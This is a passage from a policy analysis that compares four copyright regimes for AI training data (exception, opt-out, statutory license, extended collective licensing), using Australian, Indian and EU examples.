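| Exception | Nobody, once the developer has lawful access | The legislature, at zero | Rights owners, if training harms them more than lawmakers expected | The EU's rule for scientific research |
| Opt-out | Owners who object | Owners who opt out can negotiate, others get nothing | Owners whose notice fails, or developers who miss a valid one | The EU's general rule |
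| Statutory license | Developers report and pay, owners register to collect | A tribunal or government committee | Owners if the rate is too low, developers if it is too high | India's proposal |
| Extended collective licensing | A society negotiates, and nonmembers who object opt out | The society and developers, sometimes with a tribunal | Nonmembers whom the society underpays or cannot find | Australia's second leaked option |

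In practice, an opt-out rule is much closer to free use than to a permission requirement. Most creators will either not know about the rule or not act on it, and opting out later does not remove a work from a model already trained on it. A developer that misses a valid opt-out notice risks a lawsuit, but only if the owner can discover the copying.

A statutory license removes that risk, which is its main attraction for users. Australia already has one for education, which lets teachers copy from any source without checking permissions or worrying about liability (Copyright Agency, 2025). The comparison with AI is imperfect because a school copying a chapter does not usually compete with the book's author. A royalty also cannot make up for every use. In its submission to the government, the Copyright Agency raised the use of Indigenous cultural material in breach of First Nations protocols,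 which some communities would want to refuse at any price.

Extended collective licensing seems the best of the four for owners and developers too small to negotiate, if a tribunal can review the fees and owners can easily opt out. Its critics are right that the collecting society could become a monopoly, and large rights owners could opt out and make better deals, leaving the license with the less valuable works. Even a well-designed license will bring in little money if companies can avoid it by training in another country. Australia could address that by charging companies that sell AI models to Australians, wherever they trained them, but that would invite the same American trade complaints as its law on paying for news.
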